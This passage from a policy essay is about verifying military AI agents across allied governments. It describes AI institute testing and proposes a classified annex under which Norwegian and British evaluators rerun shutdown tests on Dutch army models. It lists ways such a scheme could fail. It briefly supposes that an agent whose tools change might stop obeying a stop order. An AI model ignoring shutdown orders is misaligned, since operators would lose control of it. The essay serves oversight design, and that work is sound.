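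The institutes have shown that several governments can agree on how to test a model, but none of their exercises required one government to prove its compliance to another.

Some testing takes place out of public view. CAISI, the American institute, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). Its agreements with developers "support testing in classified environments", according to NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI. Developers often give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI also convenes a taskforce with experts from the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, among others.

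A model tested in a classified environment can still be a commercial one. There is no public sign that CAISI, AISI or any other institute has tested a model that a military or intelligence service built or retrained for its own use, or that one ally's evaluators have tested such a model belonging to another ally. Such tests may have taken place in secret, but they would give no assurance to countries outside the arrangement.

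### A classified annex with evaluators from two allies

A small group could try inspections before a larger agreement depends on them. Suppose the Netherlands, Norway and Britain all accept a duty to test that operators can control their military AI agents. All three belong to NATO, so they already have common rules for handling secrets. The Dutch army would go first:

1. A classified annex lists the army's frontier models by code number, the control tests each must pass, and the events that count as incidents. Only cleared officials in the three countries can read it.
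2. The army tests each model before using it and sends hashes of the model and the log to the other two governments. It does so again after every significant update.
3. Twice a year, one Norwegian and one British evaluator visit. They pick models at random from the list and repeat the shutdown tests on Dutch machines against a dummy network. They may not take files or notes out of the building.
4. The evaluators compare a sample of the agents' logs with the army's incident reports. The army may cover up names and targets, but it has to offer another way to answer the question, as under managed access.
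5. Both evaluators sign a public summary, or publish a short statement that they disagree.

The summary might read: "The army declared between five and ten models. We retested three, and all stopped when ordered. The army delayed one incident report and refused one request for access." Unlike the Paris Call's promise to publish non-sensitive findings, this format would show readers where information was missing. A Dutch inspector could still decide whether the secrecy was justified.

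The scheme could fail in several places, most seriously at the first step, where the evaluators choose from a list that the army wrote. An army that wanted to hide a reckless programme would leave it off the list. Whistleblowers, intelligence and estimates of computing power might expose a large omission, but probably not one retrained model on a few racks of machines.

The evaluators could also be spies. Coe and Vaynman note that the CIA penetrated inspection teams in Iraq. Even an honest evaluator might face a conflict if she watched a Dutch agent use an unknown flaw that also exists in British hospitals' software. The annex would have to specify in advance whether she may warn London, preferably by requiring the army to warn both allies about flaws that endanger essential services.

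A less dramatic risk is that evaluators will be too polite. The British evaluator knows that Dutch engineers may inspect British agents next spring, and neither team gains much by embarrassing the other. Adding a Norwegian evaluator makes a tacit agreement harder, though all three armies might share an interest in clean reports. Selecting evaluators at random and giving them the right to disagree publicly would help somewhat.

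The tests could also go out of date. If the army changes its agents' tools or instructions every week, a model that obeyed a stop order in March might not obey one in June, even if its hash hasn't changed. The evaluators would need to hash the surrounding software and settings too, and "significant update" would need a strict definition.

The Dutch army's model may well come from an American company, whose contract or government could bar foreign evaluators from handling it. Washington's request to withhold commercial models from AISI makes this a practical concern. The three governments would have to include a right of inspection in their purchase contracts, and they would get better terms if they bought together.

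If the United States joined, the agreement would cover the agencies the allies most want to check, but Congress might insist on a presidential veto like the one over chemical weapons inspections. The other members could accept the veto if the public summary listed each use of it, and if any country that refused a visit lost the right to send evaluators to the others until it allowed one.
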